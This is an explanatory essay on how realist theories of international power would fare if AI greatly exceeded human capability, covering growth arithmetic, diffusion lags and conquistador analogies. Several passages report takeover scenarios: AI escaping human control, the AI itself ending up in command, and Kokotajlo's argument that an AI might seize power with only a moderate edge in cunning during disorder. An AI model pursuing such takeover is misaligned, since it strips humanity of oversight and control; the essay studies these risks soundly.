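# International power and realist theory if AI greatly exceeds human capability

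## What do realists mean by power, and what would superhuman AI put in question?

Realism is a family of theories in international relations. Realists explain world politics by competition among states for power and security, which they trace to the absence of any government above the states. They count Thucydides, Machiavelli and Hobbes as predecessors. The best-known modern versions come from Hans Morgenthau, whose main work appeared in 1948; Kenneth Waltz, who published his in 1979; and John Mearsheimer, who was still adding to his in 2026. Realists developed these theories in a world where humans do the thinking, inventing and commanding. Several companies now say they want to build machines that would do all of this better than people. If they succeeded, some of what realists take for granted might stop being true.

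### Anarchy and what follows from it

Realists use "anarchy" to mean the absence of any authority above states that can protect them or enforce their agreements. Anarchy in this sense can coexist with trade, treaties and long stretches of peace. But a state facing an invader has no equivalent of the police to call, so it must rely on its own army and whatever allies it has. Realists call this condition self-help. Dunne and Schmidt (2014) count self-help among the ideas that all realists share, together with survival as the first aim and "statism", the belief that states are the actors that matter.

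The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations* starts the realist tradition with Thucydides, who wrote the history of the war between Athens and Sparta in the fifth century BC. He thought the real cause of the war was the growth of Athenian power, which frightened the Spartans into fighting, rather than the incidents just before it. On this reading, Athens could bring about the war just by growing more powerful, without attacking Sparta.

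A related problem is the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others less safe and provoke a response. Suppose a state builds missiles only because it fears its neighbour. The neighbour can see the missiles but not the motive, so it builds some too, and both end up worse off, though neither wanted a fight. Realists disagree about how often great powers are in this position. Offence-defence theorists think the dilemma eases when defending is easier than attacking, because a state can then make itself safe without threatening anybody. In *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, Rosato rejects this and argues that great powers are always in the dilemma and almost invariably compete because of it. AI does not obviously support the more hopeful view. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*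 that it could improve cybersecurity but is also a potent tool for breaking it.

States that fear a stronger or more threatening rival can build arms or alliances to offset it, which realists call balancing. Ethics & International Affairs' *Realism in the Age of Cyber Warfare* (2021) uses the old image of a pair of scales, in which frightened states add their weight to the lighter side and create an equilibrium that keeps every state alive, though each was only looking after itself. How balancing works depends partly on polarity, the number of great powers in the system. Nineteenth-century Europe had several, the Cold War had two, and for a while afterwards the United States had no equal.

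Realist theory has a mixed record of prediction. Waltz wrote in 1979 that the two-power world of the United States and the Soviet Union was stable and likely to persist, but the Soviet Union dissolved twelve years later. The article in Ethics & International Affairs gives realists more credit, arguing that anyone who had applied their ideas in 2000 would have expected the United States, China and Russia to end up as rivals, when many people hoped for partnership. Realists seem to be better at explaining why an old pattern returns than at foreseeing a break from it, and superhuman AI, if it arrived, would be a very large break.

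### Morgenthau, Waltz and Mearsheimer on power

Morgenthau traced conflict to human nature, and specifically to what he took to be a universal lust for power. In *Politics Among Nations* he listed the elements of national power as geography, natural resources, industrial capacity, military preparedness, population, national character, national morale, the quality of diplomacy and the quality of government. Nobody can measure the last four. He treated technology as part of military preparedness, along with leadership and the size and quality of the armed forces. He also warned against judging a nation by any one element alone, which he called the fallacy of the single factor. Brazil is huge and Pakistan has a very large population, but neither is a power of the first rank. Anyone who claims that AI by itself will decide who runs the world risks the same mistake, and would also need to explain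 how AI would change the other elements. That may be possible, because a machine that could negotiate, administer and invent better than any official would affect most of them, though not geography.

Waltz explained what states do by the structure of the system they are in, not by human nature. He modelled his theory on microeconomics, with states in the place of firms, and assumed that states want first of all to survive. This structure has three parts. The first is the ordering principle, which is either hierarchy or anarchy. Inside a state there is hierarchy, because one actor can command the others and enforce its commands, while between states there is anarchy. The second is the functions of the units. Inside a state the army, the courts and the tax office do different jobs, but under anarchy every state has to provide for itself, so all states do roughly the same job and this part of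 the structure hardly varies. The third is the distribution of capabilities, or how much power each state has compared with the rest, and this does vary. On Waltz's account, structure explains why governments with opposite ideologies so often behave alike, and why they are wary of cooperating even when both would gain, since each worries that the other will gain more and leave it dependent. He did not claim to predict the foreign policy of any particular country.

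Waltz's scheme helps gauge how big a change AI would be. A country that pulled ahead in AI would alter the distribution of capabilities, which has happened many times before for other reasons and which Waltz's theory covers in detail. Only a lead so extreme that its holder could command everyone else would alter the ordering principle. Rendall and colleagues mean this second case when they write that a decisive advantage in AI could turn anarchy into hierarchy. Much writing on the subject moves from the first case to the second without marking the difference.

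Mearsheimer's account is the most concrete. He separates military power from latent power, the wealth, population and technology from which a state can build military force. He measures power mostly in military terms because force is the last resort in international politics, and he puts armies at the centre, even in a nuclear world, because navies and air forces alone cannot conquer territory. As The National Interest's *The Best Defense* summarises the relation between the two kinds of power, a state's power comes from the size of its economy and population, but the state must convert these into land power before it counts as a great power. A rich country can decline to do so, or do it badly. AI could enlarge the economy, which would add to latent power but still leave the state to convert it into military power. It could also change the conversion itself, for instance if a given amount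 of wealth bought far more fighting strength than it does now.

Waltz and Mearsheimer share most of their premises but disagree about how much power a state should want. Gowan explains the difference in *A Calculus of Power*. Waltz, the usual example of a defensive realist, thinks the system tends towards equilibrium. A state that tries to dominate the others provokes them to form a coalition against it, and great powers know this, so most of them settle for defending what they have. Mearsheimer, the leading offensive realist, denies that survival is compatible with any such equilibrium. He argues that a great power can never be sure of its rivals' intentions and puts its survival at risk if it does not pursue dominance, at least in its own region. In *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, Mearsheimer (2026) still calls great-power competition endemic to the modern system, and he extends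 the analysis to the next fifty years.

Suppose one state had AI so good that no coalition could stop it. Defensive realists argue for restraint mainly because overreach provokes a backlash, but here the backlash would fail. Defensive and offensive realists might then expect much the same behaviour from the leading state. Defensive realists could still argue that a state nobody can threaten has little reason to conquer anyone. But that depends on what the state wants, and leading states have had reasons for conquest other than fear.

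### Having power and getting one's way

Realists have never quite settled whether power means the resources a state has or its control over outcomes, that is, whether other people end up doing what it wants. Morgenthau, in a definition that E-International Relations quotes, described political power as control, calling it "a psychological relation" between the people who wield it and the people they wield it over. But he then listed resources such as coal and infantry. The French scholar Raymond Aron complained of a related confusion, that Morgenthau's power is sometimes the means of politics and sometimes the end.

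Analysts usually measure power by counting resources, because they can do it before any fighting starts. Eighteenth-century statesmen believed they could measure a country's power from its population, territory, wealth, armies and navies, and most rankings of great powers still work roughly that way. Control is harder to measure, since it depends on who the other party is and what is at stake. For example, an armoured division is useful against another armoured division but not much use against someone secretly reading the defence ministry's email.

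Thucydides' account of Melos, a small island that Athens attacked in 416 BC, shows that even a side with nearly all the resources may not get what it wants. The Athenian envoys told the Melians to surrender or be destroyed, and to consider their odds rather than justice. The envoys were right about the odds, but the Melians refused because they loved their freedom and hoped that Sparta or the gods would help. Athens had to take the island by force instead of getting the quiet submission its envoys had asked for. The victory also did little to help Athens in the larger war, which it lost some years later.

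The same gap appears in the debate about AI. Even if a very capable AI gave its owner better science, more wealth and better weapons, it would take a further argument to show that the owner could use these resources to make everyone else obey. That argument would have to address what opponents could still do and how much they would be willing to suffer before giving in.

### The AI terms, and where AI stands

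Four terms are central to that debate. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far ahead of people as people are ahead of frogs or fieldmice. The political scientist James Fearon has asked how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, nobody can now conceive of. This is a fair worry about detailed predictions but a weak argument that superintelligence will not happen. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine.

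An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI improving AI. It would supposedly happen through a loop in which AI systems take over part of AI research, the research produces better systems, and those systems do more of the research, faster. The loop could involve software alone, or also designing better chips and building more of them. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages are arguably already visible in how much AI engineering now relies on coding agents (AI systems that write and test software with little supervision). Whether the loop would speed up or run into bottlenecks is disputed, and nobody has observed an intelligence explosion.

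A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to get its way against all opposition and keep doing so. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), and people who use it generally mean complete world domination. AGI and superintelligence describe what a machine can do, and an intelligence explosion describes how fast it gets there, but a decisive strategic advantage is about control over outcomes, so evidence that machines are getting cleverer cannot by itself show that their owner would have one.

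*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps, which divide largely over this step. Adherents of the "dominance doctrine" think the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI gets a decisive strategic advantage. They expect automated research to widen a small lead until nobody can catch up, and the leader to turn it into weapons that easily disarm everyone else. Adherents of the "extinction doctrine" agree about the speed and scale but expect humans to lose control of the machines, so no state benefits. The "replacement doctrine" covers everyone who thinks AI will take over much or nearly all human work without letting any one actor prevail over the rest. Many experts hedge across the three, as Amadori and colleagues acknowledge, and views within the third camp vary widely.

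Superintelligence does not exist as of late 2026, but AI can carry out long pieces of skilled computer work, though unevenly. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a system completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In 2025, Amadori and colleagues cited METR's finding that this length was doubling every seven months. Progress has been faster since. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives at least sixteen hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a length that METR considers its test tasks too short to measure reliably. Forecasts vary widely. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI could outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047.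 The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median expert date of 2050 for AGI, using a demanding definition and assuming that AGI arrives this century. In July 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus pointed to October 2032 for a first general AI system. Some adherents of the dominance doctrine named dates for superintelligence between 2026 and 2029, while a few researchers maintain that AGI is already here. Only part of this spread arises because people are forecasting different things.

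### Four assumptions that superhuman AI could disturb

Realists assume that states are the main actors. Waltz acknowledged other actors but considered them relatively unimportant. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye were among the scholars who argued that corporations and international organisations mattered more than he allowed. AI makes this dispute more pressing, because private companies build most of the leading systems. Some of the writers whom Rendall and colleagues survey think the first to reach superintelligence could take over the world, whether or not it was a state. Rendall and colleagues add that the AI itself might end up in command, a possibility no realist of the last century had to consider. The change observed so far is modest, since companies own the models but governments can still regulate the companies.

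Realists also hold that power rests on people and wealth. Mearsheimer's latent power consists of both, and Morgenthau's list depends on people too, since it includes morale and good diplomacy. A country that wants more human workers and soldiers has always had to wait about twenty years for them to grow up. Software can be copied in minutes if there are computers to run it on, and Rendall and colleagues note that AIs could become far more numerous than human beings as well as more capable. If that happened, a large population might count for much less. Wealth would probably remain important, because chips, power stations and factories all cost money.

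The third assumption is that governments can estimate one another's capabilities, at least roughly. Balancing depends on this, since a state has to know which side is weaker. Cyber weapons had already made such estimates harder. The article in Ethics & International Affairs cites the 2020 hacking campaign against American companies and government agencies, in which intruders hid malicious code in software updates for months. It argues that such weapons let middle powers hit much stronger countries in ways that rankings by armies and wealth don't capture. Those rankings still had some value, since nobody now counts North Korea as a great power because of its hackers. AI could make estimates harder still. It can't be counted the way planes and missiles can, as Rendall and colleagues observe, and tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. An outsider can count data centres, which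 are large and use a lot of electricity, without learning how good the system inside is. Two governments could then each believe that they would win a war, which is one of the standard explanations of how wars start.

Finally, realists assume that no one can rule everyone. Waltz argues that a coalition will form against any state that tries to dominate the others. Mearsheimer holds that even the strongest state can realistically dominate only its own region, because it is so hard to land an army across an ocean against a defended shore. Both arguments depend on facts about what armies can do and what rivals can do together, and those facts would by definition no longer hold if one actor had a decisive strategic advantage. The assumption has held against many ambitious empires, but none of them was cleverer than its opponents by anything like the margin that superintelligence would imply.

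## Would a lead in AI become a lasting lead in wealth and technology?

A state that wanted to become too powerful for any coalition to challenge would have to turn the best AI into wealth and technology faster than its rivals could copy the AI. Some writers think the leading state could do this without attacking anyone. Sceptics point out that rivals have caught up with technological leaders before.

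### From people to chips

Population matters to power today partly because workers produce most of a country's output. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) puts capital's share of income in rich countries at about 30 to 35%, with the rest going to labour.

AI that could do skilled work would loosen this tie. If a system can do an engineer's work, its owner can run many copies at once, so the supply of engineers depends on how many chips the country has and how well the software uses them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes this as "effectively turning capital into labor". Sytsma calculates that a machine running all week would also work 4.2 times the hours of a person with a 40-hour job, before any difference in speed or skill. Its owner could then spend part of the earnings on more chips to run more copies and earn more.

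The need for physical work would soon limit this loop, because somebody has to mine the copper, lay the cables and build the power stations. For a while, a large population of manual workers might even become a greater advantage, since cheap engineering would leave manual labour as the scarce input. Robots that could do such work, and build more robots, would remove that advantage too.

Latent power would then depend much more on chips, electricity, data centres and the factories that make chips and robots. These are distributed very differently from people. According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, the United States had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025 and China had 15%, though the United States has about 4% of the world's population and China about 17%. (GPU clusters are the banks of chips that train and run AI.) Most of the most advanced chips come from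 Taiwan, which is one reason people worry about a war there. Data centres also need a lot of electricity. In its September 2026 list, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, the research group Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest in operation, at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a big nuclear reactor.

*AI Sovereignty* (2026) models a nation's power in AI as a function of its total computing capacity, with accelerators (specialised AI chips), water and electricity among the inputs. This comes close to what Morgenthau called the fallacy of the single factor. Computing capacity would be a poor guide to power if a country had bad software to run on it, or no way of using the results.

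### Gross output and net resources

In *The Power of Nations*, the political scientist Michael Beckley (2018) argues that a country's power is better measured by its net resources, meaning its assets minus its liabilities, than by its gross domestic product (GDP). GDP counts what a country produces in a year but doesn't subtract what it must use up to keep itself going. The liabilities include the costs of production, of feeding and caring for the population, and of keeping order and guarding the borders. Since nobody publishes complete accounts of these, Beckley approximates net resources by multiplying GDP by GDP per head. If two countries have the same GDP but one has four times as many people, the more populous country scores a quarter as much. This measure helps explain how Britain could defeat China in the nineteenth century, when China had an enormous economy but needed nearly all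 of its output to feed its people.

In a Tufts Now (2026) interview, the speaker applies similar reasoning to China today. The speaker acknowledges that China has a huge population, a large military and the world's best mass manufacturing, but sees weaknesses in its dependence on imported oil, food and advanced technology, and in its debts above 300% of GDP.

In an economy run largely by AI, net resources would be a more reliable measure than the shortcut based on GDP per head. GDP per head would still measure output per person, but it would not account for the upkeep of the machines. Chips wear out or go out of date within a few years, and GDP counts a new chip as output even if it only replaces an old one. A net measure would subtract these replacements, along with the cost of protecting data centres from sabotage and models from theft, and of supporting people whose work no longer earned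 much. (How much of the wealth those people received would depend on domestic politics.) A country could therefore report very rapid growth while using much of the new output to maintain its machines and prevent public unrest.

### The arithmetic of a lead

Growth rates alone can produce overwhelming inequality if they differ by enough for long enough. Suppose a state produces 26% of world output, and AI lets it grow by 30% a year while everybody else grows by 3%. Its output rises relative to the rest by a factor of 1.30/1.03, or about 1.26, each year, so it reaches 90% of world output in about 14 years. If it grows by 100% a year, it gets there in about five.

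But this assumes that nobody else learns to do the same. Suppose rivals reach the leader's growth rate after a diffusion lag, which is the time they take to gain a capability the leader already has. The leader's relative gain then stops at 1.26 raised to the power of the lag in years. The table shows the results for both growth rates.

| | Leader grows 30% a year | Leader grows 100% a year |
|---|---|---|
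| Time to reach 50% of world output | 4.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Time to reach 90% of world output | 14 years | 5 years |
| Relative gain if rivals lag by four months | 1.08 times | 1.25 times |
| Relative gain if rivals lag by seven months | 1.15 times | 1.47 times |
| Relative gain if rivals lag by one year | 1.26 times | 1.94 times |

With a one-year lag and 30% growth, the leader's share rises from 26% to about 31% and stays there. This is a big shift by the standards of ordinary politics but far short of domination. The lag matters as much as the growth rate, so debates that consider only how fast AI could make an economy grow are incomplete.

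Estimates of how much AI would speed up growth also vary widely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) sets out the range. At the high end, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggests that growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of the decade. At the low end, a scenario based on work by the economist Daron Acemoglu adds 0.12 percentage points to growth. With that advantage, the leader in the illustration would need more than two thousand years to reach 90%. In 2025, RAND modelled an economy of autonomous AI agents and found that growth would be 3.8 percentage points faster, which would shorten the time to about ninety years. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accepts that AI able to do all human tasks would bring explosive growth, but doesn't analyse that case.

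The table also assumes that growth settles at a constant rate. If growth keeps accelerating, a fixed lag produces a growing ratio between the leader's economy and the follower's. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a toy formula in which an economy's size at time *t* is *e* raised to the power *tⁿ*. When *n* is 1, growth is exponential, and a country one year ahead of another always has an economy 2.7 times as large. When *n* is 2, the same one-year lead makes its economy 20 times as large by the second year and 148 times by the third. Though not a forecast, the example shows that a follower could stay exactly one year behind and still end up with an economy that is negligible compared with the leader's.

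### Could one country outgrow everyone else?

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) develops this possibility furthest, though Forethought calls its conclusions speculative and tentative. It argues that AI and robots together would let a country invest its output in more labour, which would produce more output, so growth would speed up as the economy got bigger. In the simplest version of its model, each country's growth rate is proportional to its size. If one country starts twice as large as another, it is eleven times the other's size by the time it has grown tenfold, and it eventually produces over 99% of world output. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

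Trade is the first obstacle to a lasting lead. Countries that trade with each other grow as a bloc, so a country with 25% of world output could not leave behind a united 75%. It would first need more than half. Forethought thinks the United States could reach that share, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. A 25% share cannot rise eightfold, but an eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's would bring the American share to a little over 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

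A leader with more than half of world output would still depend on foreigners for essential goods, such as the chipmaking machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. Forethought supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. The leader would then keep its share of world output, and if output were doubling every year, it would soon recover the loss. Being able to survive without trade would also help it negotiate terms that let it keep pulling ahead.

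Forethought finds the objection from technological diffusion harder to answer. Copying technology is faster than inventing it, which is why Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long stretches of the last century. Companies would also profit from spreading the technology. Suppose American companies had AI that could design better robots. Many of the factories and workers needed to build the robots would be in other countries, such as Germany, and rival American companies would compete to sell their services there. German factories would then have the robots and could use them to make more. To stop this, the US government would have to forbid its own companies to make very profitable sales, and those customers might turn to China instead. Forethought concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world only with a well-coordinated effort to block diffusion.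 It thinks the most likely version is a group of allies extending today's export controls on chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries.

A country with less than half the world's output could reach half in two ways, and both depend on whether the technology spreads to other countries. It can grow alone, but at 30% a year the state in the illustration would need its rivals to stay behind for four and a half years to reach 50%. Or it can rely on allies, but then it has to share the technology with them, and a realist would ask how long they would remain allies. Forethought considers a version of this worry, that if 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can outgrow the other 25. It replies that a shared ideology or binding commitments might hold the group together, but most realists would ask who would enforce the commitments.

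A leading country could also try to make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that got most of the solar system's energy while it was ahead could stay ahead even after others matched its technology. Forethought isn't sure that a country with, say, 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of these unclaimed resources.

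### When a lead feeds on itself

Sytsma gives the disagreement between the people who expect leads to fade and the people who expect them to compound a mathematical form. His model has two rival economies and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it and in hardware. Some forces close the gaps, as the follower copies the leader and the leader's own market fills up. Others widen them. Wide use produces data and experience that improve the AI, and better AI gets wider use. Where hardware is plentiful and AI does not accelerate its own improvement, an initial lead grows if

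βρ > λₓλ_z

β and ρ are the strengths of the feedback from use to quality and from quality to use, and λₓ and λ_z are the rates at which the two gaps close by themselves. In one of Sytsma's examples, both feedbacks are 0.9 and both gaps close at a rate of 0.2, so the condition holds easily because βρ is 0.81 and λₓλ_z is only 0.04. In another, the feedbacks are 0.05 and 0.1 and both gaps close at a rate of 0.25, so the condition fails.

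A shortage of hardware protects the leader's position if the leader spends its extra income on more chips and data centres, because the poorer follower can't match that spending. This holds even though the shortage keeps the leader from using its AI as widely as it wants.

Sytsma ran the model thousands of times with different settings. The follower caught up in about 20% of the runs. In 39 to 62%, depending on how long the head start lasted and how quickly capital adjusted, the leader's income was at least a hundred times the follower's within twenty years. These percentages are shares of the settings Sytsma chose to sample, and he says they are not forecasts. A run had an intelligence explosion if its settings made the technology gap widen by itself. Sytsma drew the parameter that controls this uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so over 60% of the runs would have had an intelligence explosion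 by construction. Of the runs that ended with a hundredfold gap, 96% had one. In the runs that diverged less than that, the leader ended up only about 30% richer on average.

Sytsma's model helps show how the outcome depends on the source of the lead. If AI rapidly improves itself and the follower cannot copy the improvements, the lead compounds, and Sytsma finds that the follower can do little once the leader is five times as rich. In these runs, a package of measures against the leader's chips and infrastructure at that point prevented a hundredfold gap only about 6% of the time. When the lead came from ordinary reinvestment, the same package prevented that gap in about two thirds of runs.

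### How far behind are the rivals?

The best-known case of catching up took four months. OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its comparable R1 in January 2025. Forethought thinks OpenAI's announcement made such systems much easier to reproduce, because it included a graph of how performance improved with more computing. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023.

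More recent test scores show a gap, but it is hard to convert into a lag in months. Artificial Analysis, a company that combines several tests into one index, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 in September 2026, on its page *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*. The Chinese company Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, ahead of the other open-weight models in its comparison, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). Anybody can download and run an open-weight model, so a government that wants one as capable as MiMo-V2.6-Pro doesn't need to steal it. Public scores also may not reflect the real lag, since companies may keep their best systems to themselves.

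If the leader stopped, a follower could need more or less time to catch up than its current lag suggests. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader, with less left to learn as the gap closes. With illustrative numbers, a follower six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader and needs twelve months to catch up once the leader halts. A follower with as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months. A rival that is only a few months behind may therefore still depend heavily on the leader for its progress.

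*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes how the United States tried to keep strong encryption from spreading by classifying it as a munition and restricting its export. The knowledge spread anyway through academic publications and open-source software, and the government had largely dismantled the restrictions by 2000. Export controls work badly on things that people can copy for almost nothing, and experts can take their knowledge abroad. AI models are software, so this precedent suggests they will be hard to keep secret. Controls on chips are more likely to work, because building a chip factory is much harder than copying a design.

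Theft could shorten the lag further. In March 2024 the US Justice Department charged a former Google engineer with stealing confidential files on the company's AI technology while he was secretly working for Chinese companies. A rival could also hack into a laboratory, or train its own model on a commercial model's answers. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, recommends that Washington prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. If the American side is thinking this way, whichever country leads should probably expect its rival to try.

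A country that steals a model still needs chips and data centres to run it. Sytsma collects estimates that a chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build and a data centre 1.25 to 5.5 years. If the United States has five times as much computing capacity as China, a perfect copy of the best American model would still leave China with about a fifth as many AI workers. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the post that accompanied Sytsma's study of the same name, similarly uses R1 to show that a rival can match a model without matching the economic results. The diffusion lag in the growth arithmetic is therefore longer than the lag in test scores, possibly by years. But physical bottlenecks would also slow the leader. Forethought guesses that soon after AGI, factories, machines and other physical capital would take about a year to double, which is very fast by historical standards but slow enough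 for rivals to notice.

### Inventing a technology and using it

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that inventing a technology first matters less than people usually think. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he criticises the familiar account in which a country rises by dominating a new industry and collecting its profits. He focuses on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, that are useful across most of the economy. Their benefits take decades to arrive, because firms have to reorganise around them, and go mainly to the country where the technology spreads most widely. That spread depends more on having many competent engineers than on having a few brilliant inventors.

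In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in the chemical industry, which depended on advanced science. But the United States became the leading economy, which Ding credits to the spread of machine tools and standardised parts through American manufacturing. A century later Japan was ahead in consumer electronics and some kinds of chip, but it never overtook the United States, though many people expected it to. Ding argues that this was because American firms were better at using computers throughout the economy.

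If AI follows this pattern, a country seven months behind in models but quicker to use them could end up richer than the country that invented them. Segal reports that middle powers such as India, Japan and South Korea hope that spreading AI through their economies will matter as much as inventing it. CNAS finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's priorities but is not the guiding aim for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley. Chinese models are also spreading among researchers. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that they made up 60.5% of open-weight use in scientific papers that used a single family of models. But free models spread easily in research, so this figure is weak evidence about their use in steelworks or hospitals.

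Superhuman AI could undermine part of Ding's argument. Past technologies spread slowly partly because countries had to train people to adapt them. If AI could do that work, the country with the most computing capacity could do the most of it, and the process might take years instead of decades. Some delays would remain, since firms would still have to replace old machines, and some customers, courts and regulators would be slow to adjust. Ding's cases are good evidence about technologies that needed human engineers to spread, but they are weaker evidence about AI if it can spread without them.

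### From capability to power

CNAS argues that building AGI first "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". The AI would have to perform specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. A highly capable system adds little if it costs more to run than the officials it replaces, and CNAS warns that turning an AGI lead into dominance could sometimes be unworkable.

CNAS lists five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China:

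- It could raise growth and productive capacity.
- It could give a state more influence over the world's information, including what people abroad see and read.
- It could provide new military capabilities, which the armed forces would still have to adopt.
- It could go wrong on a large scale, through misalignment (the AI pursues aims its makers did not intend) or loss of control.
- It could have political effects further down the line, including damage to a country's social cohesion.

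The list is useful because it leaves open whether more AI means more power. Loss of control would hurt the state that built the system, perhaps before anyone else. Political effects could strengthen or weaken a state. A government whose economy grew 30% a year while most of its citizens lost their jobs might be preoccupied with domestic problems, and CNAS recommends programmes to cushion the shock. Sytsma says that even the kind of economic advantage he models does not imply that the leader can compel others by force, which would also depend on deterrence, institutions and the choices states make.

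## What do past cases of extreme inequality between opponents show?

Writers who think AI could give one state command over all the others sometimes compare it to the Spanish conquest of Mexico. Amadori and colleagues quote a passage from *Superintelligence Strategy* in which the only country with superintelligence is as overwhelming as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs. Sceptics can point to Vietnam. Spain and the United States both had an enormous advantage, but Spain ruled Mexico for three centuries, while the United States withdrew from Vietnam. The outcomes differed largely because the two powers had different kinds of advantage and were trying to do different things with them.

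### Cortés and Pizarro

Hernán Cortés landed on the coast of Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. The Aztecs ruled from Tenochtitlan, a large city where Mexico City now stands, and took tribute from many other cities. Cortés entered Tenochtitlan as a guest, seized the emperor Moctezuma and tried to govern through him. In the summer of 1520 the inhabitants rose against the Spaniards and won the first round of the war, even though the Spaniards had guns, horses and steel. The Spaniards fought their way out at night and lost several hundred men.

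Cortés recovered by finding allies. He took shelter in Tlaxcala, a city hostile to the Aztecs, and organised a general uprising. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannon, 13 boats and 80,000 to 200,000 local allies for the final assault of May 1521, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors and 400 boats. On these figures, between one in 80 and one in 200 of the attackers was Spanish. Smallpox had reached Mexico by then and was killing people on all sides. Tenochtitlan fell in August, less than two and a half years after the landing. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with their allies and ruled them too.

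Balancing only protects states that can identify the threat. The Spaniards' local allies acted as realists would expect when they combined to bring down the Aztecs, the dominant power in the region. But anyone who judged power by counting warriors would have seen a thousand Spaniards as useful auxiliaries and not as the next empire.

Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The empire was just coming out of a civil war between two brothers, which began after their father died, probably in an epidemic. Atahualpa, the winner, had tens of thousands of soldiers near the town of Cajamarca, but he brought only a few thousand attendants, most of them unarmed, into the square to meet Pizarro. The Spaniards ambushed them, killed a great many and captured Atahualpa, while losing almost no one. His generals held back while he was a prisoner. Pizarro took a huge ransom in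 gold and silver and then had Atahualpa executed.

Pizarro captured the emperor in an afternoon, but the Spaniards needed forty years to complete the conquest. In 1536 Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, rebelled and besieged them in Cuzco. By then the Incas had learned to trap horsemen in narrow valleys, and they killed several hundred Spaniards. The siege failed, partly because other Andean peoples fought on the Spanish side, but an independent Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572.

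### The Portuguese in the Indian Ocean

Kokotajlo's third conqueror is Afonso de Albuquerque, who governed Portugal's possessions in Asia. He took Goa in 1510, Malacca in 1511 and Hormuz in 1515, usually with one or two thousand men. He captured Malacca, one of the richest ports in the world, within about two months, and a few dozen of his men died. Ports like these and a chain of forts let the Portuguese make other merchants pay for permission to sail.

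The Portuguese owed much of their power in Asia to their ships, which carried heavy guns and could usually beat anything they met at sea. Disease did not help them, since people in Asia had lived with the same infections for centuries. On land they depended on local partners. Albuquerque lost Goa within months of taking it, and an Indian sea captain helped him recapture it. According to *Indigenous Assistance in the Establishment of Portuguese Power in Asia*, pious Europeans of the time explained the expansion as the natural triumph of the true faith.

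Albuquerque also failed to take Aden in 1513, and a Chinese fleet drove Portuguese ships away from the coast near Guangzhou in 1521. The Portuguese held ports and sea routes for a long time, but they never came close to ruling India or China.

### How much did technology matter?

Kokotajlo uses these cases to argue against the assumption that taking over the world first requires more power than everyone else combined. He thinks the conquerors had better technology, though not overwhelmingly better, and more experience of such ventures. Portugal had been seizing ports along the African coast for about a century, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. Kokotajlo imagines Cortés giving all his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them to use it and leaving. He doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country much better than the Spaniards did. An AI might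 therefore need only a moderate lead in technology and cunning to take over, especially in a time of disorder.

Historians disagree about which of the conquistadors' weapons mattered. Times Higher Education's *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* reports that Matthew Restall credits the long steel sword rather than guns or horses. The reviewer objects that even a few horses were a great advantage against people who had none and no effective defence against them. Either way, the decisive weapons were centuries old in Europe. Restall also maintains that the conquistadors were civilian adventurers without military training. If so, their advantage in experience was smaller than Kokotajlo supposes, or it came from something other than soldiering.

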